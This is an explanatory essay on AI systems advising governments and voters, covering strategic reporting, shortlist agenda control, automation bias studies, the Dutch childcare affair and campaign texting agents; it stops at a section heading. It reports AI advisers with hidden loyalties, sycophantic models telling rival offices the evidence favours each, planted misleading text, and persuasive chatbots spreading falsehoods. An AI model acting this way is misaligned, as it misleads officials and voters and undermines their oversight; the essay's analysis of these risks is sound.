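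A supplier that demonstrates only its system's accuracy tells a ministry little about how good the ministry's decisions will be. Those also depend on how much officials relax their checking of the system's advice, which only experiments can show.

### Advisers who want something else

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser either finds a suitable option or has nothing to offer. But officials often need a number, such as how much money a project requires, and an adviser can skew it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and has somewhat different aims. The adviser faces no direct penalty for misreporting, and the decision-maker can't verify what it says. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of such models, gives public spending as a typical case, in which both sides want to spend roughly what a project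 needs but the adviser prefers to spend slightly more.

Suppose a road programme could need any amount from nothing to €100 million, all equally likely, and a human adviser wants the minister to spend €12 million more than the true need. If she took his figures literally, he would add €12 million. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and she could no longer infer the true need from an exact figure.

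The adviser can still credibly give the minister a vaguer report, which says only whether the need is below or above €26 million. She then spends the middle of the range he reports, which is €13 million or €63 million. The border is €26 million because an adviser who sees exactly that need would like her to spend €38 million, which is equally far from €13 million and €63 million. He therefore gains nothing by lying. The minister keeps full formal authority, but she spends €63 million whether the programme needs €30 million or €95 million.

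An adviser can report more precisely when its aims are closer to the official's. In the same set-up, an adviser with a bias of €4 million can distinguish four ranges, and one with a bias of €1 million can distinguish seven. An adviser with a bias of €25 million or more can't convey anything credible. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof but confirmed that the theorem is correct.

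Large language models don't seem to behave like this adviser, at least by default. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a true value between 0 and 1, told them how far above it they should want the receiver's response to be, and collected almost 40,000 messages. The models mostly reported the true value plus their assigned bias. On a scale where 1 means that a message reveals everything, the pooled scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the bias, while the maximum allowed by the theory ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. The pooled scores exclude one model, Llama, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

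A minister who knows this bias can subtract it. The study's decoder had learned the bias from cases where the true value was available. A minister without such cases would overspend by €12 million every time without knowing it.

The models with stronger reasoning could also play the vaguer strategy when given a hint. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicts, they gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other models almost never did, even with the hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models have the skill but don't use it unprompted. A supplier, or anyone else who writes a model's instructions, could prompt it to do so.

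The theory also gives a minister some defences. According to *Signaling Games*, two advisers who both know the truth can sometimes keep each other honest, provided their biases are small and she can respond to a disagreement in a way that neither likes. She may also be able to trust an adviser's ranking of which projects need more money, even if the adviser would inflate every budget, but only if the adviser has no favourite among the projects.

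### Whoever writes the shortlist

An adviser with agenda control can also settle a decision without shading a single figure. Voting theory shows how far this can go.

Suppose three ministers have to choose between a bypass (A), a rail link (B) and repairs to the old road (C). The transport minister ranks them A-B-C, the environment minister B-C-A and the finance minister C-A-B. If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B with the votes of transport and finance, B beats C with the votes of transport and environment, and C beats A with the votes of environment and finance. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another.

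Now suppose they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the one left over. Whoever sets the order can obtain any result:

- To get the bypass, start with rail against repairs. Rail wins and then loses to the bypass.
- To get the rail link, start with the bypass against repairs. Repairs win and then lose to rail.
- To get the repairs, start with the bypass against rail. The bypass wins and then loses to repairs.

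Tactical voting doesn't solve this. If the first vote is rail against repairs, ministers who think ahead know that rail would lose to the bypass in the second vote and that repairs would beat the bypass. Their first vote is in effect a choice between the bypass and repairs, so repairs win. The person who sets the order can still get any of the three results, but needs a different order for each.

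An AI system that prepares a shortlist can determine the outcome without setting a voting order. If it shows the ministers only two of the three options, they choose the bypass when repairs are left out, the rail link when the bypass is left out, and repairs when the rail link is left out. Each minister votes freely, and the system's reason for dropping an option, such as that it exceeds the budget, may be true.

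An adviser who writes a shortlist has the most power over groups with deep disagreements, which coalition cabinets often have. A single minister with settled preferences is less vulnerable, because she picks the best option on the list and loses only if the one she would have chosen is missing. A committee is also less vulnerable when one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, because that option wins whatever the order of voting, as long as it is on the list.

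*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and has the power to override the recommendation. An official given a shortlist would also need to see what the system left out and why.

### Hidden loyalty

An adviser has a hidden loyalty when it serves the interests of someone other than its principal without the principal's knowledge. In the road-contract model, the minister then believes that a is 0.9 when it is really lower. But a system could suit her perfectly in 38 of 40 awards and favour one company in the other two, and its average would still be 95%. If she has a 14.5% chance of studying each award, she misses both of those two about 73% of the time. Even if she studies one of them, an award to a slightly worse bidder may look like a close call.

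The vendor of an AI adviser has the easiest opportunity to shape its advice, and can do so without bad intentions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system whose vendor has already limited what it will recommend. The organisation can change its instructions and its staff can rephrase their questions, but neither can loosen limits that the vendor built in through training.

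Park tested this by giving models twenty decisions between two options and changing the circumstances to try to reverse their usual recommendations. He compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, and leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. When the models ranked the people affected by a decision, alignment training also changed whose interests came first.

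Some of this rigidity is desirable, because a ministry should want a system that won't recommend an unsafe bridge, however urgently the minister asks. The evidence on commercial models is also indirect, because vendors don't release the versions from before alignment training. Still, a ministry that buys such a system gets priorities that it didn't choose and may not be able to see. Park calculates that a system that normally favours one option 99% of the time has to move about three times as far from its default to reverse its recommendation as one that favours it 90% of the time. If an adviser is unusually consistent, that may reflect a limit the ministry can't change.

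A vendor can also serve its own interests through the technical standards around a system. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how this happened to earlier software meant to act for its users. In 2019 Google, which sells advertising, announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. The rules reduced what ad blockers could block, though they didn't ban any ad blocker. Google gave security and performance as its reasons, and may well have been sincere.

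Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Platform companies sit on the governing board of the foundation that now maintains it, while user organisations and public-interest groups have no formal standing in the foundation. If a government's adviser can only search databases that such a standard supports, the people who write the standard have some control over what the adviser shortlists. The standard is young, though, and Gamba and colleagues think users and the public can still challenge it.

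A foreign state could put pressure on a supplier within its jurisdiction, or plant misleading text in documents it expects the system to read. An insider could change the system's standing instructions or the weight it gives to price, and would know which decisions matter and which ones the minister checks. A single change by either might influence more decisions than a bribed official could, and would leave no payments to trace.

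### Are human advisers any better?

Human advisers have all of these faults too. Civil servants write a minister's briefings, decide what she sees and often outlast her. Some want promotion, some support another party, and a few take bribes. Aghion and Tirole's model is about people, and AlgorithmWatch accepts that opacity, bias and unclear influence have always been risks in government.

Software is easier to test than a civil servant, because one can ask it the same question a thousand times and change a single word each time. AlgorithmWatch ran a small test of this kind, in which it asked a model to rate the same argument for nuclear power under two different names. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to a research institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. The lower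 score was odd, because many people would find the argument more convincing if it came from an opponent of nuclear power.

The comparison with human advisers fails most clearly when one model advises many offices. Suppose ten ministries each have an adviser with a 10% chance of secretly favouring a certain company. On average, one ministry gets biased advice, whether the advisers are ten people or one shared model. But the chance that all ten ministries get biased advice is one in ten billion with ten people whose biases are unrelated, and one in ten with a shared model. If the shared model is biased, no unbiased ministry is left to notice the problem, and asking another ministry for a second opinion would produce the same advice.

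AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who ask similar questions may mistake similar answers for a consensus. A model can also give officials conflicting answers. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model replied to two emails about regulating AI. The email from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, supported strong rules, while the one from the office of Friedrich Merz expressed concern about the burden on business. The model told each office that the evidence better supported its own side, both times with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the politician addressed, but the model may have been responding to the different concerns in the emails. Similar changes in other tests had no such effect. A civil servant who told both offices what they wanted to hear would risk being found out when the offices compared the advice, but two offices with separate chatbot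 accounts may never compare their answers.

An adviser's speed also affects how much the minister decides herself. While a human adviser spends a week writing an options paper, she has time to ask other people. If a system ranks several hundred bids in minutes, her own reading becomes the slowest step, and whoever wants the contracts signed will notice the delay. In a well-run ministry, she might use the time saved to check more awards. But if the ministry uses it to take on more contracts, she will again have more than she can check.

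The comparison is closer on opacity, because a minister can't see inside a civil servant's head either. But she gets to know him. Aghion and Tirole suggest that bosses become better at monitoring their subordinates with experience, and a minister who has caught an adviser exaggerating will trust his next paper less. Her experience with an AI system may suddenly lose its value, because the vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name. The ministry can make up for some of this by testing every new version on cases like its own. Testing is much less useful for detecting a hidden loyalty that affects only a few decisions, since the testers would have to guess which company or kind of contract to try.

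## Do officials check the AI advice they approve?

An official who has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. That is enough time to read a short summary and a recommendation, but not to open the application, compare it with the attached documents and look up the rule. If an AI system recommends a decision on every file and gets 95% of them right, 20 of the day's recommendations are wrong, and they look just like the other 380.

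If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 files a day. If she picks them at random, she will find two or three of the twenty mistakes and have to sign the other 352 decisions without looking at the files. If she instead reads all 400 summaries before signing, she will find only the mistakes that show up in a summary, which the same system may have written.

In theory, an official has less reason to study a file as her adviser improves, and a workload like this one may make close study impossible anyway. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also reports that earlier research linked time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on decision aids. But experiments on how people use a machine's advice have had more mixed results than the theory or the workload would suggest.

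### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. At worst, an official would approve anything the system recommended. She may also accept advice selectively, for example by approving a refusal at once when it confirms her suspicions about an applicant but reading the file closely when it doesn't. Or she may reject good advice because she trusts her own judgement too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A remedy for one of these errors can worsen another. If a ministry makes her justify in writing every decision to overrule the system, she will reject less good advice but have a new reason to accept bad advice.

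People have died both because operators relied too much on automated systems and because they rejected correct information from them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems misidentified friendly aircraft. Three people died, partly because established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

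Automation bias can also make people overlook things. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) describes automation bias as a risk when governments evaluate their own policies. An evaluator might accept an AI system's finding that a job scheme worked, even though local office staff say otherwise. She might also never ask about the people who dropped out, because the system didn't flag them. Experiments usually measure how often people follow bad advice, because that is much easier to count than how often they fail to ask a question.

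### Judges who see a risk score

Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from American courts, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone or demand cash bail. In dozens of places, judges see the Public Safety Assessment, a far simpler tool than a language model. It uses only age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

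*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge an algorithm's risk assessment if the case number was even and withheld it otherwise. In the preliminary data, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge demanded cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the assessment and 25.2% without it, so the assessment appears to have had little effect on how often the judge demanded cash bail.

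But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare the judge's decision with the recommendation in each case. The decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of cases without the assessment and 75.5% with it. With the assessment, the judge demanded bail more often where it was recommended and less often where it wasn't, and the two changes cancelled out. A ministry that tracked only its overall approval rate could therefore miss that an AI adviser was changing who got approved.

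The changes didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations to demand bail (162 of 335), so the changes don't look like blind acceptance. This independence was probably useful, because Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the assessment would have led to more unnecessary bail. A language model they tested in place of the judge also did worse. The data are interim, and today's language models might do better.

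*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. This trial is closer to the example of the 400 files, because Utah judges made this first decision from documents on a screen, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Here the judges were harsher than the assessment. When it recommended release without bail, they demanded bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation, and about 72% of the time if they had. Across all cases, judges agreed with the recommendation about 42% of the time when they hadn't seen it and about 48% when they had.

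The assessment was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. In both places, seeing it moved decisions about six percentage points towards it, which is a real but modest influence. The raw Utah figures can't show whether the judges demanded bail too often, because nobody knows what the defendants would have done if released without it.

Judges may also be unusually willing to disagree with a machine. They have legal training and are used to overruling people, and the public can find out which judge made a bad decision. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. An official whose name never appears on the letter to the applicant has less incentive to examine the decision closely.

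### Security decisions and civil servants

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. This pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology and that more knowledge corrects this. But the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they don't measure how often the advice misled people. The survey took place in 2022, mostly before the public had encountered chatbots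 like ChatGPT.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public sample. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public sample.

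These results suggest that training can teach people when to trust a machine, but the study can't prove it. People who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways, and a lot happened in AI during the three years between the surveys.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. I am wary of this figure. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as expected if they included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

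The experiments closest to ordinary government work come from the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. In two studies of 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second study, however, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

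A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, and this time no selective acceptance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. If that is the reason, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal. The comparison with a human expert also doesn't rule out that officials defer far too much to both.

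| Study | Who decided | Main result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues; Ben-Michael and colleagues, Wisconsin | A judge, 1,891 real cases | Agreement with the score up 5.6 points; accuracy not significantly changed | Modest influence, no blind acceptance |
| Imai and colleagues, Utah | Judges, 9,855 real cases | Bail against about 72% of release recommendations, down from 80% | Frequent rejection, possibly unjustified |
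| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | 16% to 25% changed their answer after AI advice | Reliance varies with knowledge of AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | 8.3% against 18.2% followed wrong advice | Training may reduce blind acceptance |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,509 other participants, 1,345 civil servants | No more deference to algorithms than to experts; selective acceptance in one study | Selective acceptance can occur, but officials may learn to avoid it |

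None of the participants in these experiments got advice from a language model. A risk score is a number, so an official who disagrees with it has to find her own reasons. A chatbot writes out reasons for its advice and answers her objections, which could help her find a mistake or talk her out of a justified doubt.

### Why checking the facts is not enough

An official could check every fact in a chatbot's answer and still end up with a slanted briefing. This could have happened in AlgorithmWatch's test on AI regulation, where a model wrote to the offices of two rival politicians that the evidence favoured their own side. The prompt introduced the user as a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament. It instructed the model to draft replies to two emails, be "maximally helpful" to the recipient, and pick a side in each reply.

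Both emails said that the sender wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainty, but this common precaution didn't help. Every fact in both replies may have been true, since strong rules could limit the power of large companies and also burden small ones. A fact-checker in either office might have approved the reply, and could have found the problem only by seeing the other reply or asking the same question from the opposite side.

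AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* attributes such reversals to details like a minister's name, but this example can't establish that because more than the name changed. AlgorithmWatch doesn't name the model, and it presents its tests as a small-scale illustration, not a measure of how often such reversals occur. In some other tests, the chatbot pointed out that the prompt asked it to support a particular view.

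Still, some guidance encourages officials to write prompts of this kind, with context such as "this is for Minister X". Some government guidelines advise trying several prompts for each task, and AlgorithmWatch supports this advice. This would help, but it would also take up some of the time the chatbot saved.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes in more detail the related tests in which a model rated the same argument under different names. Loi ran 15 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the ratings didn't change in eight of the 26. Each model usually saw all the names one after another in a single conversation, so Loi couldn't tell whether a rating changed because of the name or because of what came before it.

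He therefore ran a larger study, with a separate request for each rating, and registered the design in advance. It collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one evaluation system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.64 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans, and 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK. An argument about civil rights got almost the same rating under both names, so the model didn't simply prefer one group to the other. It probably marked the national security argument down because it seemed an odd one for CODEPINK to make, though Loi says his study doesn't isolate this cause. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

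The source of a claim can be a legitimate reason to trust it more or less, as Loi argues, and an official may want her adviser to consider it. But the models in his tests didn't do so consistently. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument because it was out of character for the politician who supposedly made it. In another, it raised its rating of a different argument for the same reason. An official who receives only the rating can't tell whether the source raised it, lowered it or had no effect.

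Sycophancy is a broader problem, in which a model fits its answers to the user's views. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more than a less flattering model.

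These were private quarrels, and a minister may take more care over a budget than over a quarrel with a friend. But if the result carries over to policy, the more an adviser agreed with officials, the more they would trust it and the less likely they would be to check its advice. Sycophancy also makes selective acceptance harder to notice. Officials who ignore unwelcome advice at least know that somebody disagreed with them, but a sycophantic adviser may never give them any.

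An official could check a model's advice by asking a second model. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that on legal questions, models from different companies agreed with one another much more than people did, even when the wording of the prompt varied. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models largely agreed about political and other statements when no source was given, but that naming a source could shift their ratings. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that using different models to classify Russian news reports for a political science study led to opposite conclusions. Disagreement between two models gives the official a reason to look more closely, but agreement is less informative because both may have learned the same mistake.

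Human judgement also varies for bad reasons. *Generative Gap Filling* cites Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. An official who rejects a chatbot because its answer depends on a name in the prompt should also check whether irrelevant details affect her own decisions.

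### How human review failed Dutch parents

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that a human check can find real mistakes without protecting anyone. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model (not a language model) to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The authority sent the highest-scoring applications to a civil servant for manual review, so in theory a person looked at every suspicious case.

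According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. She could look for problems in the file, but she couldn't check whether there had been a good reason to select it. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

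Even a careful reviewer would have struggled to discover the discrimination from the files she was given. Suppose there are 1,000 applications from citizens and 1,000 from non-citizens, and 10% of each group contain a paperwork mistake. If the model selects 50 applications from citizens and 400 from non-citizens, reviewers will find about five mistakes among the citizens' applications and 40 among the non-citizens'. Every finding is correct, but non-citizens are eight times as likely to face a demand for repayment. To see the unfairness, somebody has to compare the selected applications with the ones nobody reviewed.

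The tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could be ruinous. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. A reviewer who found a missing receipt therefore both confirmed the model's flag and triggered full repayment. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, supported this strict interpretation until October 2019.

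Some people inside the tax authority did object. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published a report titled *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month.

People made many of the worst decisions in this affair, including the strict reading of the law. Investigators also singled out some families because of the childcare agency they used, not because of a score. A better model would not have saved those parents. But the review step might have helped others if civil servants had seen the reasons for each score and had the power to forgive small mistakes. In a similar dispute under way in France, Medaglia reports that civil society groups have challenged the family allowance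 fund's risk-scoring algorithm, arguing that it assigns higher risk to single mothers and people with disabilities.

### When people and AI decide better together

Suppose the official with 400 files has time to read them all. She overrules the system 40 times, catching 15 of its 20 mistakes but also changing 25 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. That leaves 30 mistakes instead of 20. She caught three quarters of the errors and spoiled fewer than 7% of the correct recommendations, but she still made the results worse because a good system produces far more correct recommendations that she could spoil than mistakes that she could fix.

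This seems to happen in practice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI system working alone. That gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks such as writing. Few of these experiments could have used anything like current models.

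Vaccaro and colleagues also found that a person and an AI system together tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell good advice from bad. The finding suggests that human review will do less for accuracy as AI systems improve, which is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep the final say. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people already tend to override algorithmic advice in the wrong cases.

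Real officials have done better than that, though. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff in an American child welfare office who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

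The 400 files would need a similar arrangement. The official would have to know something that the system doesn't, such as what the applicant said by phone, and have enough time to use it. The system could also help her decide where to look. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that lawyers can measure how uncertain a model is and use this to decide when to be sceptical. If the system flagged the 48 files it was least certain about, and half of its mistakes were among them, she could find ten mistakes in a day instead of two or three. She would still approve the other ten unread. If she used a few of her 48 checks on randomly chosen files that the system hadn't flagged, she would at least learn over time how often it is confident and wrong.

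## What do AI agents do in election campaigns, and do voters still choose freely?

Voters also get political advice from AI systems, including agents that work for a candidate. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used AI agents to answer voters' text messages, and somebody set up dozens of websites, some posing as local news, that a popular chatbot then cited. In experiments, AI systems changed political opinions within minutes and did it better than expert humans. But most of the effect faded within months, and few of the voters a campaign contacts have a long conversation with its agent. The greater danger to voters' agency is that they may not know who is trying to persuade them or whether the claims are true.

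### How a campaign texting agent works

American campaigns sent huge numbers of texts before they had AI to answer the replies. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024) cites an estimate of 15 billion in 2022, or about 50 for every phone in the country.

Suppose a candidate for Congress hires Convos, a company that sells texting agents. Her staff give Convos her biography, platform, policies and events to prepare the agent, as Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that Convos advises campaigns to have the agent say a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, although Campaigns & Elections describes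 Convos's agent as sending it.

After that, if a voter texts back to ask what the candidate would do about potholes, the AI agent writes an answer from the approved material. Convos promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. The agent stops if the voter opts out, but otherwise he can keep texting for as long as he likes. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm Vector Political, says some people talk to the firm's agent for hours. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the campaign then gets the transcript and can see what the voter cares about.

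The agent acts for the campaign, which sets its goal. That goal may be to learn voters' concerns or to change their minds. The agent chooses little except its words, but it speaks to voters on the candidate's behalf. The candidate has approved the material it uses, but probably not each reply. Neither KERA News nor Campaigns & Elections describes anyone approving replies before they go out, and a 30-second response time would leave little time for that when an agent can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

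Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a company that does organising and fundraising for progressives, told KERA News that the risks outweigh the benefits. A chatbot could give voters false information, or somebody could provoke it into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. A sensible answer can also cause trouble. If the agent infers from a candidate's platform that she would repair rural roads first, a voter may support her because of a promise she doesn't know she has made. He can't easily hold her to it after the election, because the only records are on his phone and in the campaign's files.

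Vector Political told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 texts. In July, Santalucia said that 5% to 10% of people respond and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had about half of them by July. These are the companies' own figures, and they are hard to check because many clients don't want the public to know they use AI. One known client is Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who paid the texting company Daisychain $170,000, according to the Hindustan Times.

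Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't support. His campaign used AI texting anyway, because he thought it would help people feel that somebody was listening to them.

AI agents can help campaigns listen to voters. In *Forget Deepfakes*, Jackson and Martin (2024) interviewed Shamaine Daniels, a candidate who had used an AI caller named Ashley. Ashley could ask voters open-ended questions, then transcribe and summarise their answers. It cost her much less than a conventional poll, which in 2023 cost $15,000 for two questions. Daniels thought her platform might have been very different if she had had it in earlier campaigns. Voters gain much more agency if their answers change what a candidate plans to do than if she only uses them to find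 a better pitch for the plans she already had.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change whom people wanted to vote for. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, before and after chatting with a model that argued for one of them. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. This is roughly four times the effect measured for traditional ads in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less.

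David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. The effects were larger among 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The conversations took about six minutes on average, Rand said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects didn't depend on hiding that purpose.

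A related study in Science by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues looked at what makes a chatbot persuasive. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the most persuasive models were those that gave the most information, not those that told the best stories or adapted their arguments to each person's beliefs. They also gave the most misinformation, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of accurate ones. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warned that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful.

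*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages a model had customised for the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These findings weaken the common fear that a campaign's AI model will study each voter and find a message they can't resist.

Earlier studies mostly compared AI with ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared it with much more skilled persuaders. They ran four experiments in which a total of 6,923 participants had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three, the conversations were about political issues, such as British policy proposals, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them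 world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat on another subject. None of the human groups came close.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
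| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but the coaching didn't significantly improve their results. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

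The AI won mainly because it wrote more. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

A campaign whose texting agents follow Convos's advice to open with a sentence and a question gives up some of this advantage. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a campaign can run thousands of copies of it.

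Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of a campaign's claims depends heavily on which model it buys.

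A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by having AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that AI can prompt such actions, but also that its effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. In their own fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

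### One operator with thousands of personas

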